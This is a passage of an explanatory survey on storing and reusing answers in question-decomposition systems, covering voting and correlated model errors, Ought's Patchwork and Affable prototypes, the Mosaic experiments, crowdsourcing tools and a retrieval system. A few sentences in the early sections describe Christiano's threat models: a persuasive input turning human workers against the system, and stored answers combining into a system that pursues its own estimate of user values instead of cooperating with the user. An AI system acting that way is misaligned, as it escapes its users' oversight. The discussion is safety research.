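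The formula holds only if the right answer is more likely than its rival and the votes are independent. These conditions were mostly met in the experiment. When the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the model got some moves wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such errors by discarding responses that were very long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of confused reasoning.

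### Mistakes that most voters share

Voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. Christiano distinguishes between one copy of a person behaving badly by chance, which the other copies can outvote, and a clever argument persuading the person to sabotage the work. Showing the argument to ten copies doesn't help, because it will persuade all of them.

Suppose all workers give the same wrong answer to 1% of questions and make independent mistakes on 4% of the rest. The overall error rate is again about 5%, but a majority vote of five reduces it only to 1.06%, compared with 0.12% if all mistakes were independent. No number of votes can reduce it below 1%. Voting increases the error rate on a question that most workers get wrong in the same way. If 60% of workers give the same wrong answer, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

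Language models repeat many of their mistakes when they answer the same question again. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model answer each question eight times. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in 746 cases, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. More votes from the same model would have done little to correct these mistakes.

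Models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding other models to the vote helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

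Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent voters a group of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In one experiment, five models with two different prompts each served as ten judges of pairs of responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors across five lookups of the same stored answer have a correlation of 1, so the five lookups count as one vote.

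A mixed group of models is more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a majority vote of the three leading models.

How often models make the same mistake also depends on the type of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) estimates the error rate that remains however many models vote. This rate was close to zero for competition mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ, and 3% for difficult science questions. It was 14% on a broad multiple-choice test, partly because wrong answers coincide more often when there are only ten options. Voting on answers before storing them should therefore work better for calculations than for questions of fact or judgment.

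### Checking the table entry by entry

A check for shared mistakes has to do more than repeat the question. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, then gave the model that evidence and had it answer again. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is a good reason not to store an answer, but most wrong answers did not change. The researchers combined this test with a measure of whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, and accepted only answers that scored well. They accepted about 55% of the unanimous answers to the medical exam questions, and 9% of those accepted were wrong. A system could store the accepted answers and send the rest to an expert.

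A table makes expert review more practical because the expert can check each response once, before many trees rely on it. William Saunders describes an extreme version of his lookup table, which a safety team writes in advance. It covers 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and simple code to combine their answers. Trust in such a system depends on the team's design and testing rather than on the good sense of individual workers. One drawback is that the table may have no entry for a question with a typo, which a person could understand.

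Christiano considered testing a set of 100 million queries for inputs that would turn H against the system. He estimated that one person writing a query every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people 2 million. He still thought the test was feasible, because one attempt can produce many queries and people need to test only those that might be attacks.

A few entries in a memoization table serve most requests. If a pool of a million subquestions follows Zipf's law, the 1,000 most common account for 52% of all requests. An expert could review the answers to those 1,000 in 250 hours, at 15 minutes each.

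A table can give harmful results even when every entry looks right. In one of Christiano's examples, a system asks what the user wants and then which behaviour would best satisfy those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values instead of cooperating with the user. Ought was similarly concerned that some failures would go unnoticed because no worker sees the whole tree. Review before storage also can't prevent false matches or stale answers, because in both cases the entry was right when the expert approved it.

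## Patchwork and Affable, the prototypes that stored human actions

In 2018, Ought built two programs, Patchwork and then Affable, that save H's actions and replay them. In both, a user at the command line acts as H and types one action at a time. Christiano had already written a simpler program of this kind, the Memoizer, in *alba* for an earlier training scheme. It stores the user's actions and prompts the user only in new situations. The scheme required a powerful learning algorithm that nobody had, so the Memoizer stood in for it. Christiano wrote that this version "will actually work, but good luck getting it to do anything".

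Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork in Python. In a July 2018 progress update, Ought described it as groundwork for the next version of Mosaic, a web app for question trees. That version was to support several users and extensive automation. Patchwork was a test program, and its developers warned that users would probably run into bugs and that it was probably not powerful enough for a complete version of HCH.

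### What H sees and does

A context in Patchwork shows the question, a scratchpad for notes, and the subquestions H has asked so far. It also has pointers to the answers, to the workspaces that produced them, and to the previous version of the current workspace. All of these pointers start out closed. Ought's documentation lists four commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ask` | Starts a workspace for a subquestion and adds a closed pointer to its answer |
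| `scratch` | Replaces the contents of the scratchpad |
| `unlock` | Opens a pointer, so that the next context shows the data behind it |
| `reply` | Answers the question and ends the work on it |

A closed pointer appears as a label that begins with a dollar sign, such as `$a1` for the answer to the first subquestion or `$w1` for the workspace that produced it. If H opens `$a1` and the answer is 250,950, the next context shows `[$a1: 250950]`. H can hide data from the next worker by typing it in square brackets.

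Suppose someone asks "What is [351] * [5019]?" H sees "What is `$1` * `$2`?" and can answer it in five actions:

1. Open `$1`, which shows 351.
2. Ask "What is [300] * `$2`?"
3. Ask "What is [50] * `$2`?"
4. Ask "What is `$a1` + `$a2` + `$2`?"
5. Reply `$a3`.

H never opens `$2`, so all five contexts would look the same if the second number were 6127. After H has done this once, Patchwork can replay the five actions for 351 times any number. The workers answering the subquestions still have to open the numbers to multiply and add them, and most of those contexts will be new. If the root question gives both numbers in plain text, every root context contains 5019, so Patchwork can't reuse any of the root actions for 6127.

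### How Patchwork finds a match

Patchwork keeps its data in a datastore that gives each piece an address. If someone enters a piece that is already there, the datastore returns the address of the original. It treats two pieces as identical if they print as the same text, including the addresses of anything they point to. Identical parts share an address, so this comparison also covers the data stored at those addresses. For example, two lists of a million items are identical if their first items have the same address and their remainders do too.

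The scheduler, another part of the program, decides which context to show to which user. It also saves each context with H's action. When the same context comes up again, the scheduler takes the saved action itself, on the assumption that H is a pure function. The printed text of a context shows an open pointer with its data and a closed one only as a label, so two contexts can match even if the data behind their closed pointers differs. Reusing the action is safe as long as H would do the same thing again, because H chose it without seeing that data.

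Everything visible, including the notes, still has to match exactly. If H writes "The total so far is 57" on the scratchpad, the contexts that follow will match only when the total is 57 again. Writing "The total so far is [57]" hides the number behind a pointer, so later contexts can match even when the total is different.

### Lists of any length

The list-length example comes from Ought's taxonomy, which records it as two workspaces, one for a non-empty list and one for an empty list. In Patchwork, H needs seven contexts across the two workspaces, one more than in the taxonomy's notation, because H has to open the answer "Yes" or "No" before reading it.

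| What H sees | What H does |
|---|---|
| "What is the length of list `$1`?" | Asks "Is `$1` empty?" |
| The above, with `$a1` closed | Opens `$a1` |
| The above, with `$a1` showing "Yes" | Replies 0 |
| The above, with `$a1` showing "No" | Asks "What is the remainder of list `$1`?" |
| The above, with `$a2` closed | Asks "What is the length of list `$a2`?" |
| The above, with `$a3` closed | Asks "What is 1 + `$a3`?" |
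| The above, with `$a4` closed | Replies `$a4` |

A list with one item is enough to record all seven actions. H first works through the workspace for a list with items. The remainder of that list is empty, so H then works through the workspace for an empty list. From then on, the scheduler can handle this question for any list.

Three kinds of subquestion remain, and two of them are just as easy to automate. Patchwork's users write a list as a pair of the first item and the rest of the list, so a worker who opens a list sees either two closed pointers or nothing. To check whether the list is empty, the worker opens it and replies "No" or "Yes", which takes three contexts. To find the remainder, the worker opens the list and replies with the second pointer, which takes two. The worker never opens an item in either case, so the stored actions apply to lists of names, prices or whole books.

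Adding one is harder, because the worker has to read the number. "What is 1 + 7?" and "What is 1 + 8?" are different contexts, so H has to do 1,000 small additions for a list of 1,000 items, although later lists can reuse them.

H can avoid this by storing numbers as lists of digits, starting with the last. To add one, a worker opens the last digit. If it is between 0 and 8, the worker replies with that digit plus one and a pointer to the remaining digits. If it is 9, the worker asks for one plus the remaining digits and puts a 0 in front of the answer. When no digits remain, the worker replies with 1. This takes 14 contexts, which brings the total for the whole task to 26.

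H encounters all 26 while measuring one list of ten items, since counting to ten uses every digit and one carry. Measuring that list takes 138 actions, and the scheduler replays 112 of them. A list of 1,000 items takes 13,446 actions, all of which the scheduler can replay.

Other tasks require H to read more of the data. Patchwork's documentation gives the example of checking whether a list of letters is in order. Going through the list works as before, but H has to open two letters to compare them. There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible pairs, so H could eventually record all the comparisons. If the items were surnames, a limited set of actions would still be enough, because H could compare them letter by letter. But if the list ranked job applicants by suitability, H would have to read about both applicants to compare them, and new contexts would keep appearing indefinitely.

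### Using an answer before it exists

Patchwork evaluates lazily, so H can pass on an answer before anyone has produced it. H can ask a question, put its closed answer into a second question, and put the second question's closed answer into a third without waiting. Work pauses only if H opens a pointer before its data is ready.

This helps reuse because a closed pointer looks the same whether or not its answer has arrived. The scheduler can replay a stored action in either case, so it can run far ahead of the human workers. If the answer is identical to data already in the datastore, the program redirects the new pointer to the existing address. Ought's taxonomy also suggests delaying subquestions until someone needs their answers, which would avoid work on those that nobody ever needs.

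The drawback is that a worker who passes on a closed answer can't notice anything wrong with it. Patchwork's developers give the example of a subquestion that fails, perhaps because of bad wording, and the next worker gets "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Workers would pass on a wrong number in the same way. In the plain-text version of 351 × 5019, the root worker sees each partial product and might notice that 300 × 5019 can't be 15,057. With closed pointers, the root worker adds up whatever comes back, and replayed actions do the same.

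The developers considered giving each subquestion two possible follow-up contexts, one for success and one for failure. The system would continue with the likelier one, much as a processor guesses which branch of a program to run next. If the guess was wrong, the system would switch to the other context and discard any work that depended on the first. This scheme would catch failures that workers report, but not wrong answers that they don't flag.

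### Loops that no user sees

Replaying actions can also lead to endless loops. Suppose H answers "Is `$1` older than `$2`?" by asking "Is `$2` younger than `$1`?", and the next worker answers that by asking the first question again about the same two people. A human worker might eventually notice the loop, but the scheduler would keep replaying the two actions without showing either context to a user again.

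The developers added an explicit check to prevent such loops. A loop like the one about ages repeats both the context and the data behind its pointers. A repeated context alone doesn't indicate a loop, because "What is the length of list `$1`?" comes up 1,001 times for a list of 1,000 items, with a shorter list each time. Other endless trees never repeat exactly, such as one in which every worker adds an item to a list and then asks for its length.

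A budget for each workspace would stop all of these. In Ought's taxonomy, H decides how much of the budget a subquestion may use, and any unused part comes back with the answer. If every subquestion gets less than the workspace above it, the tree has to end. Patchwork had no budgets, but its developers expected strictly decreasing budgets to make the loop check unnecessary.

### Budgets reduce the number of matches

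H needs some idea of the budget to decide whether to ask more subquestions or reply immediately. But if the context shows the budget, a question with 812 actions left no longer matches the same question with 811. In the list example, each of the 1,001 workspaces about length would start with a different budget, and every action inside them would reduce it further. H would have to handle nearly all of the 13,446 contexts. Patchwork's developers expected budgets to reduce cache hits substantially and suggested three remedies.

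One option is to show the budget only to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some of his programs. Budgets between one and a million then appear as one of seven numbers, so the 26 contexts for list length become at most 182. But a worker who sees 1,000 may have anything from about 550 to 5,500 actions left, so a plan that needs 2,000 may run out partway through. And if H chose an action with 5,000 actions left, the scheduler will replay it in a workspace that has only 600.

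The budget could also go behind a pointer. A worker who doesn't need to know it would leave the pointer closed, so the list actions would still need only 26 contexts. A worker who does need it could ask for the nearest power of 10. Answering that question means opening the exact budget, so its context will often be new, but the workspace above sees only the rounded number. This adds a subquestion each time and depends on workers realising when to ask. A worker who forgets may start a large piece of work with almost no budget left.

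The third suggestion was to replace exact matching with software that predicts H's action and treats sufficiently similar contexts as equivalent. Such software could learn that the budget rarely matters for list length, but it would also have to learn where the budget does matter. A worker with three actions left should probably reply with a best guess, while one with 3,000 should investigate. Unlike exact matching, prediction can lead the system to take an action that H never chose in that context. Ought's earlier attempts to predict human judgments had not gone well enough to make this an easy replacement.

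### Affable turns actions into code

Derek Elkins joined Ought in November 2018 and wrote Affable, Patchwork's successor, in Haskell. Ought (2018) describes it as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a simple language of functions. When Affable reaches a case it has no code for, it prompts the user for an action, which becomes the code for that case.

Affable can export these actions as fairly readable Haskell. The seven actions for list length, for example, amount to a program like this:

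```haskell
listLength list =
  case isEmpty list of
    Yes -> 0
    No  -> onePlus (listLength (remainder list))
```

The wording of each question becomes the name of a function, and a closed pointer becomes a variable. When H opens an answer and acts differently depending on its contents, the program gets a branch for each possibility.

Affable also keeps all its data in an SQL database, a standard format that other programs can read. Ought expected this to make it easier to find bugs, later move to a web app, and add planned features such as distillation.

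### Two questions that automate a whole language

Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions could automate any computation. He chose the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation an ordinary computer can carry out. Everything in the language is a function, including numbers. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input.

He implemented a standard procedure for evaluating lambda terms, the CEK machine, by asking and answering questions in Affable. The machine keeps track of the term it is working on, the values of the variables, and what it still has to do afterwards. Elkins asked what two small terms evaluate to:

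| Term | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (λx.x)(λy.y) | A function that returns its argument receives λy.y | λy.y |
| (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) | A function takes two arguments in turn and returns the first | λw.w |

Once Affable had stored the actions for these two questions, it could evaluate all later lambda terms without human help. These included terms that raise one number to the power of another and terms whose evaluation never ends. Running forever is correct for the latter, so a system that stopped every loop would evaluate them incorrectly.

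A lambda term is a variable, a function, or one term applied to another, and the first example contains all three. In the second, y received its value more recently than x, so the machine also has to look past y to find x. Larger terms take more steps, but the steps are of the same kinds because the language has so few parts.

Elkins checked the result by reading the stored actions as code. Testing could not cover every lambda term, because there are infinitely many, but a reader can compare a short program with the language's known rules. Elkins was checking his own work, and Ought mentions no formal proof. Even so, this kind of review covers far more than having an expert approve stored answers one at a time, because each rule applies to any number of inputs.

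A mistake in a rule spreads just as far. If H forgot to carry when adding one to a number that ends in 9, the system would give the wrong length for every list of ten or more items. Measuring shorter lists would not reveal the mistake, but someone reading the code would have a good chance of finding it.

### Why this does not carry over to open questions

H can measure a list without reading its items, but has to open a film review to judge whether it is favourable. The context will then match only if the same text comes up again. If Affable exported H's actions for 500 reviews as code, the part for judging them would be a list of 500 cases, each with a review and a verdict. It would contain no general rule, so anyone checking the code would have to judge all 500 reviews again.

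Stored actions could still automate the routine work around those judgments. If the question is how many of the 500 reviews are favourable, the system can go through the list, send H the same question about each review and count the answers. H would still have to make the 500 judgments. The time saved depends on how much of the task is routine, and for many research questions the judgments probably take most of the time.

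Ought's taxonomy describes meta-execution, a method that gets more reuse out of ordinary language by hiding the question from H. H instead answers "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 points to a description of the question that H can open word by word and letter by letter. Any action H chooses after opening only some of the words can be reused for every question that shares them. For example, if H opens only "What is the length of list", the action applies to all questions that start this way. However, each action in the original tree now needs its own tree.

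Ought points out that a system with pointers and subquestions can carry out any computation, for instance by having each worker perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In principle, then, there is no limit to what H could automate this way, but H has to know which steps to take. Elkins already had a complete set of rules for evaluating lambda terms, and he showed that Affable could learn them from two examples. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for deciding whether an argument is sound. People can often judge this without being able to explain how, and if they can't break their method into steps, the system has nothing general to store.

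Correctness is also easier to define for formal tasks. If two people evaluate the same lambda term and get different results, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point out. But two careful readers can disagree about an argument without either breaking a rule. The first reader's judgment would still go into the table, and the scheduler would replay it as if it were as certain as a formal result.

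At the end of 2018, Ought hoped to narrow the gap by having people in later experiments split questions into finer steps that look more like algorithms for reasoning with concepts. It also planned to combine Affable with its web apps. In 2022, according to Ought's project page, it released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for programs that combine many calls to a language model. With such a library, a programmer specifies in advance how to split a task, and the model makes the judgments that are hard to turn into rules.

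Neither Patchwork nor Affable provided figures on how often actions repeat when people work on open questions. Ought ran its 2018 experiments with groups of people on two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, neither of which could replay stored actions.

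## Experiments and crowdsourcing systems in which people gave the answers

Mosaic, the web app Ought used for its experiments with question trees, had no automation, so a person had to handle every subquestion, even one that someone had already answered. In July 2018, Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation, and to run only small, cheap tests with about five people until then. The tests were meant to find out how much harder a question becomes when nobody sees the whole tree. But by the end of the year, Ought had run a longer series of experiments in Mosaic without a cache.

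Ought first expected a human manager to hand out the tasks. This was harder than Ought had thought, so the web developer Zak Miller added a scheduler to Mosaic. The scheduler handed out the tasks, but people still did all the thinking. It spread people across the questions, kept two people from working on the same workspace at once, and scheduled subquestions before their parent questions.

### Seven sessions in Mosaic

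In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Together the participants spent about 50 hours, including time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

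A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. Sessions lasted an hour, so participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

These figures put the overhead at between 6 and 24 times the work of one person. If every turn takes equally long, reuse could cut one hour to ten minutes only if five out of six turns were repeats, and two hours to five minutes only if 23 out of 24 were. Reuse could hardly have saved that much work in a tree about a single passage, where many subquestions concern particular sentences. If Ought meant clock time, the overhead in labour may have been even larger, because several people may have worked on a question at once.

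Some of the overhead came from the format. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and might have made the problems harder than necessary. It came to prefer limiting the amount of text entering and leaving each workspace, for example to 400 characters. Participants also had no settled norms on questions such as whether to use up a subtree's time budget or return it. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

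In Relay, Ought's other app, people reused earlier work through notes. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and then left the workspace to the next person. Participants solved 4 of 40 puzzles in about 47 hours, and some inherited bugs from earlier participants.

### Oracles

Because the trees were too slow for one-hour sessions, Ought introduced oracles, participants with full background information and an unlimited budget who answered subquestions directly. Ought gave them the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, such as those that people could clearly answer by splitting them further, and left the more interesting ones to the other participants.

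For the worker who asked the subquestion, an oracle's answer has the same effect as a stored answer, because nobody has to work through the tree below it. If every question splits into two, down to five levels below the root, the full tree has 63 questions. If an oracle answers one of the two subquestions at each level, the oracle handles five questions, the other participants handle six, and the remaining 52 are never asked.

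But an oracle has to answer a subquestion every time it comes up, so a subquestion that appears in ten trees has to be answered ten times, while a table needs only one answer. An oracle can also answer new questions, which a table can't, and because it has read the whole passage, its answer may well be better than the tree's would have been. An experiment with oracles can show whether people can solve the remaining branch when they get good answers from the others, but not how often a stored answer would have been available or what would have happened if one had been wrong.

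### Large trees in 2019

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to work out answers through a tree of subquestions and had them judge answers instead. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that splitting any interesting task took an extremely large tree. In the new experiments, one expert gave an honest answer to a question, such as what a music critic thought of an album, and another gave a plausible but wrong one. A judge who could read at most 650 characters could ask the experts up to six questions before trying to pick the honest answer. Each of these questions also got two rival answers, and a different judge chose between them.

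The new trees also grew too large. If every judge asked all six questions, three levels would produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on a tree with 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the root question. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. Like the use of oracles, this change removes branches from the tree without reusing any answers.

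In a later experiment, Ought (2020) limited the trees to a depth of two and showed each participant one step of an argument without the other steps. Participants disagreed a lot about whether steps were valid. Storing and reusing the first judgment of each step would have hidden this disagreement.

### No count of repeated subquestions

Neither Ought nor any successor project appears to have published a count of repeated subquestions, and the count can't be inferred from the totals Ought did publish. The tree that ran for two months had 195 assignments for 42 subquestions, but at least 129 of those were needed even without repetition, because the root question and each subquestion required two expert answers and at least one turn by a judge. Ought had also begun to consider giving the same subtask to several people and voting on their answers, which would add deliberate repeats.

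Ought posted links to the five trees from its second Mosaic session, so it was possible to count repeats in at least those trees. The count would depend on the definition of a repeat. Participants typed their own questions in a hurry, so probably few of them matched word for word. Reusing stored actions requires whole contexts to match, which would be rarer still. Trees about the same passage might share subquestions, such as what a certain paragraph is about, but trees about different passages would have little in common. Where an oracle answered a question, the tree has no subquestions below it, so any repeats that might have occurred there can't be counted.

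The sample is also small. Fifty hours would fit only 2,000 full 90-second turns, and participants spent part of that time on discussion. A count from such a short trial would probably underestimate the savings from long use.

### Storing answers from paid workers

Crowdsourcing researchers did store human answers, since they had to pay for each one. They worked with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people post short tasks, such as labelling a picture, and workers complete them for as little as a cent. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *TurKit*, presented a tool for programs that put questions to these workers. Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdsourced Databases*, proposed Qurk, a database system that asks workers for whatever it can't look up or compute. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012), in *AUTOMAN*, built a programming system that keeps hiring workers until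 enough of them agree. The three systems have different rules for reusing an answer:

| System | What has to match | Where the design allows reuse | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurKit | The position in the recorded run | Later runs of the same script | Time and memory needed to replay a run |
| Qurk | The task, unless a trained model can answer it | The same query and later ones | Nothing in 2011; later, the cost of matching pictures |
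| AutoMan | The question as the program defines it | Any program with access to the same database | Accuracy, cost and speed of new answers |

None of these tests measured how often an answer collected for one task was useful in another.

In all three systems, a programmer decides in advance how to split the task and word the questions, so two programs that share a question function use exactly the same wording. Mosaic's participants chose both the split and the wording as they went. Little and colleagues suggested letting workers decide how to break down a problem, but left this for future work.

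### Reuse after a restart

A TurKit script is a JavaScript program in which some function calls go to people. One example asks five workers in turn for something to see in New York City and shows each the ideas so far. Other workers then vote on pairs of ideas to rank the list. When the script reaches a question that nobody has answered yet, it posts the task and stops. TurKit later runs the script again from the first line. The programmer marks expensive calls with `once`, which makes TurKit save their results in a database, so the next run reads the first idea from the database, posts the request for a second one and stops again.

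TurKit saves results in the order in which the script produced them, and every run goes through this list from the start. It finds a result by its place in the list, not by the question's wording. If a script asks the same question twice, TurKit pays for two answers, as voting requires. Dai and colleagues' later table for language models lets the programmer choose between repeatable and independent uses. TurKit always treats calls within a run as independent and always repeats the saved result when the same call is made in a later run.

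This only works if the script reaches its stored calls in the same order every time. Little and colleagues give the example of two lines that each draw a random number, one for a and one for b. If the first run stores 5 for a and 7 for b, and the programmer swaps the two lines, the next run assigns 5 to b and 7 to a. TurKit stops the script if a call uses a different function from the one on record, but here both lines use the same function, so it doesn't detect the swap. When a change to the script no longer fits the stored list, the programmer can clear the database, but this also deletes paid answers to questions that haven't changed.

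Little and colleagues looked at 20 TurKit scripts from a year of experiments, including scripts for writing descriptions, sorting photos and reading blurred text. The scripts had posted 3,829 tasks, most of them to several workers, and paid $364.85 for 29,731 responses, or about 1.2 cents each. Replaying the largest script, which had 956 tasks, from storage took 10.6 seconds, while the first response to a one-cent task took four minutes to arrive on average. TurKit repeats all the machine's steps on each run, much as a system with stored actions does, so replay gets slower as a script gets longer. A script that loops forever would eventually need too much storage.

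The figures show that replay takes little computation, but they don't show that storage reduced the number of answers anyone had to buy. Without storage, a TurKit script that asks one question at a time would never finish, because each run would post the first task again and stop to wait for it. A conventional program that kept running while it waited would have posted the same 956 tasks. If a program crashes or its author fixes a bug, TurKit's storage preserves the answers already paid for. Researchers can also share a script with its database so that others can repeat an experiment without hiring workers. In both cases, the answers are reused for their original task.

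Mistakes could still spread within a single run. In the experiment with blurred text, each worker saw the guesses of earlier workers and tried to improve on them. One passage was almost perfect after 12 rounds, but Little and colleagues found that poor early guesses could mislead later workers.

### Reuse between queries

Qurk's design comes much closer to a shared table of stored answers. A user writes a database query that contains a question for people, such as "find all the images that show a flower". Before Qurk posts a task, it checks a Task Cache for the result of an identical task. It also checks a Task Model, a learning algorithm trained on workers' earlier answers, which can answer in their place once it is accurate enough. If neither can supply a result, Qurk posts the task to Mechanical Turk and adds the new answer to the cache and the model's training data. The `minConfidence`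 setting specifies how many workers have to agree before Qurk uses an answer.

Marcus and colleagues give the example of a query for the name and phone number of each company's chief executive. The query calls `findCEO` twice for every company, once for the name and once for the number, but a worker's reply contains both. For 100 companies, the cache therefore reduces 200 calls to 100 tasks within a single query. Later queries can reuse the replies, although a reply becomes out of date when the company changes its chief executive.

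Marcus and colleagues also wanted to reuse answers for similar but not identical questions. If workers have ranked all the products in a table, Qurk could use their answers to rank only the red ones. This is safe if each worker compared the products independently of the rest of the list. A cache that required the whole query to match could not reuse these answers.

Much like the software that Stuhlmüller hoped would imitate H, the Task Model is meant for cases without a match. Marcus and colleagues proposed treating workers' answers as correct, both for training the model and for deciding when it was good enough to take over. The model would then learn any mistake that most workers make, and the accuracy check would miss it because the answers used for checking would contain the same mistake.

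The 2011 paper proposed a design and reported no measurements. *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (Marcus, Wu and colleagues, 2012) describes later work, which focused on having people compare items to sort them or match them across two tables. According to MIT News' *Making crowdsourcing easier*, the cost of one such matching task fell from $67 to $3. Showing workers small batches of images instead of pairs made the task seven times as efficient, and filtering the images first gave a further threefold gain, but neither improvement came from the cache.

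Filtering does involve a kind of reuse, though. Workers first note features such as hair colour, and the system uses their answers to select which images other workers should compare. Suppose there are 30 photos in each of two tables, which makes 900 possible pairs, and three equally common hair colours. With 60 answers about hair colour, the system can rule out about 600 pairs, because each answer applies to all 30 pairs that contain the photo. This reuse doesn't depend on the same question coming up twice by chance, because the programmer has split the task so that one answer serves many comparisons. A wrong answer also affects many comparisons, so if a worker gets someone's hair colour wrong, the system may never show that photo next to its true match.

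### Collecting votes before accepting an answer

An AutoMan program contains a question, a budget and a confidence level (95% by default). The system hires workers, sets their pay and determines when it has enough votes. For a question with five options, it starts with three workers. If all three chose at random, they would have a 4% chance of agreeing (5 × (1/5)³), so AutoMan accepts a unanimous answer. If they disagree, it hires three more and requires five of the six to agree.

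Barowy and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which of five cartoon characters did not belong. Two workers chose SpongeBob SquarePants and the third chose Kermit the Frog, so AutoMan posted three more tasks. One of them expired, and AutoMan offered it again at twice the pay. After an hour and ten minutes, five of the six workers had chosen SpongeBob. The answer cost 36 cents, and the worker who had chosen Kermit received nothing.

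AutoMan saves each worker's answer as it comes in, so a program can resume a vote if it stops halfway, or if the budget runs out and the programmer adds more money. When a program asks a question, AutoMan first looks in its database for saved answers to a question with the same signature, and hires workers only if it needs more votes. If the programmer changes the question, AutoMan treats it as new. Barowy and colleagues note that reuse works "even for different programs" as long as the database is kept. The programmer has to make sure that a question's answer shouldn't change when it is asked again, because AutoMan can't check this.

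The confidence level only measures whether the agreement could be due to chance. It is not the probability that the answer is right, because workers who misunderstand a question in the same way will also agree. In one test, AutoMan asked how many spoiled apples were in a picture, with "none", "one" and "more than one" as the options. Workers disagreed about what "spoiled" meant, and their votes split almost evenly between two of the options. AutoMan kept hiring until one answer reached the threshold. When votes split evenly between two of three options, each of the two gets more votes than it would if workers chose at random, so the winner may be little better than a random pick between them. A program that later reused this result would receive a single answer, and the disagreement would be visible only in the stored votes.

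The researchers tested AutoMan on three tasks. For the cartoon question, they collected 93 responses, of which over 80% were correct, and simulated many votes by shuffling them. AutoMan rarely needed more than six responses to reach a very high confidence level. It also remained accurate in simulations with much less reliable workers, but these simulations spread the wrong answers evenly over the other four options, which is a favourable assumption because it rules out one wrong answer being especially popular. For counting objects in pictures, they asked 71 questions and employed 861 workers, about 12 per question. Half of these tasks finished within 2 minutes and 35 seconds.

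The third task was to read car number plates from 72 very difficult photos. The researchers ran it twice, and 91.6% of the 144 readings were correct. AutoMan had therefore accepted about 12 wrong readings, despite its 95% confidence level. So many readings are possible that two matching ones are enough to rule out chance, but two people can easily misread the same blurred character in the same way. The average cost was 12.08 cents per plate, about what two workers receive at AutoMan's starting pay of six cents.

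The second run asked about the same 72 photos, so it could have tested reuse. But workers evidently read the plates afresh both times, since one run took just under three hours and the other just under one. If AutoMan had taken the second set of readings from its database, the total cost would have been about $8.70 instead of $17.40, but every plate that workers misread in the first run would also have been wrong in the second.

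## Tests of stored subquestion answers in language model systems

*DeFT-RAG*, a language-model system published by Dingyi Kang and Bingzhe Li in 2026, appears to provide the most direct measurement so far of how often an answer to one question saves work on another. Kang and Li ran it on 1,000 questions with one shared store and recorded what share of the subquestions it could answer from the store.

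The questions need facts from several documents. One asks when the home city of the company behind Barton Premium Blend, a whiskey, elected its first black mayor. The system works through it in steps:

1. The main model sees the original question and the answers found so far, and writes one subquestion: "What is the name of the manufacturer of Barton Premium Blend?"
2. The system retrieves ten passages of text, and a smaller model selects the relevant ones.
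3. The main model answers from these passages: Sazerac Company.
4. The smaller model judges whether the answers so far are enough. If not, the main model writes another subquestion.

Two more rounds give New Orleans and then the 1970s, and a final call uses these answers to reply to the original question. None of the subquestions has subquestions of its own, so reusing a stored answer here saves the work of answering one subquestion rather than a large subtree.

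### Subquestions that stand on their own

Sazerac also makes Blanton's, another whiskey. A question about Blanton's can lead to the same subquestion, "In which city is the headquarters of Sazerac Company located?", and the system can then reuse the stored answer, New Orleans. This works only because the subquestion names the company, so the prompt includes an instruction to replace descriptions with names the model has already found.

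The system looks for a stored subquestion with the same wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If there is none, it takes the five most similar ones, and the smaller model estimates the probability that one of them asks for the same thing. The prompt tells it to answer no if the two subquestions differ in entity, property, time, place or scope, or if either refers to something without naming it. The system reuses the stored answer if the probability is at least 0.8.

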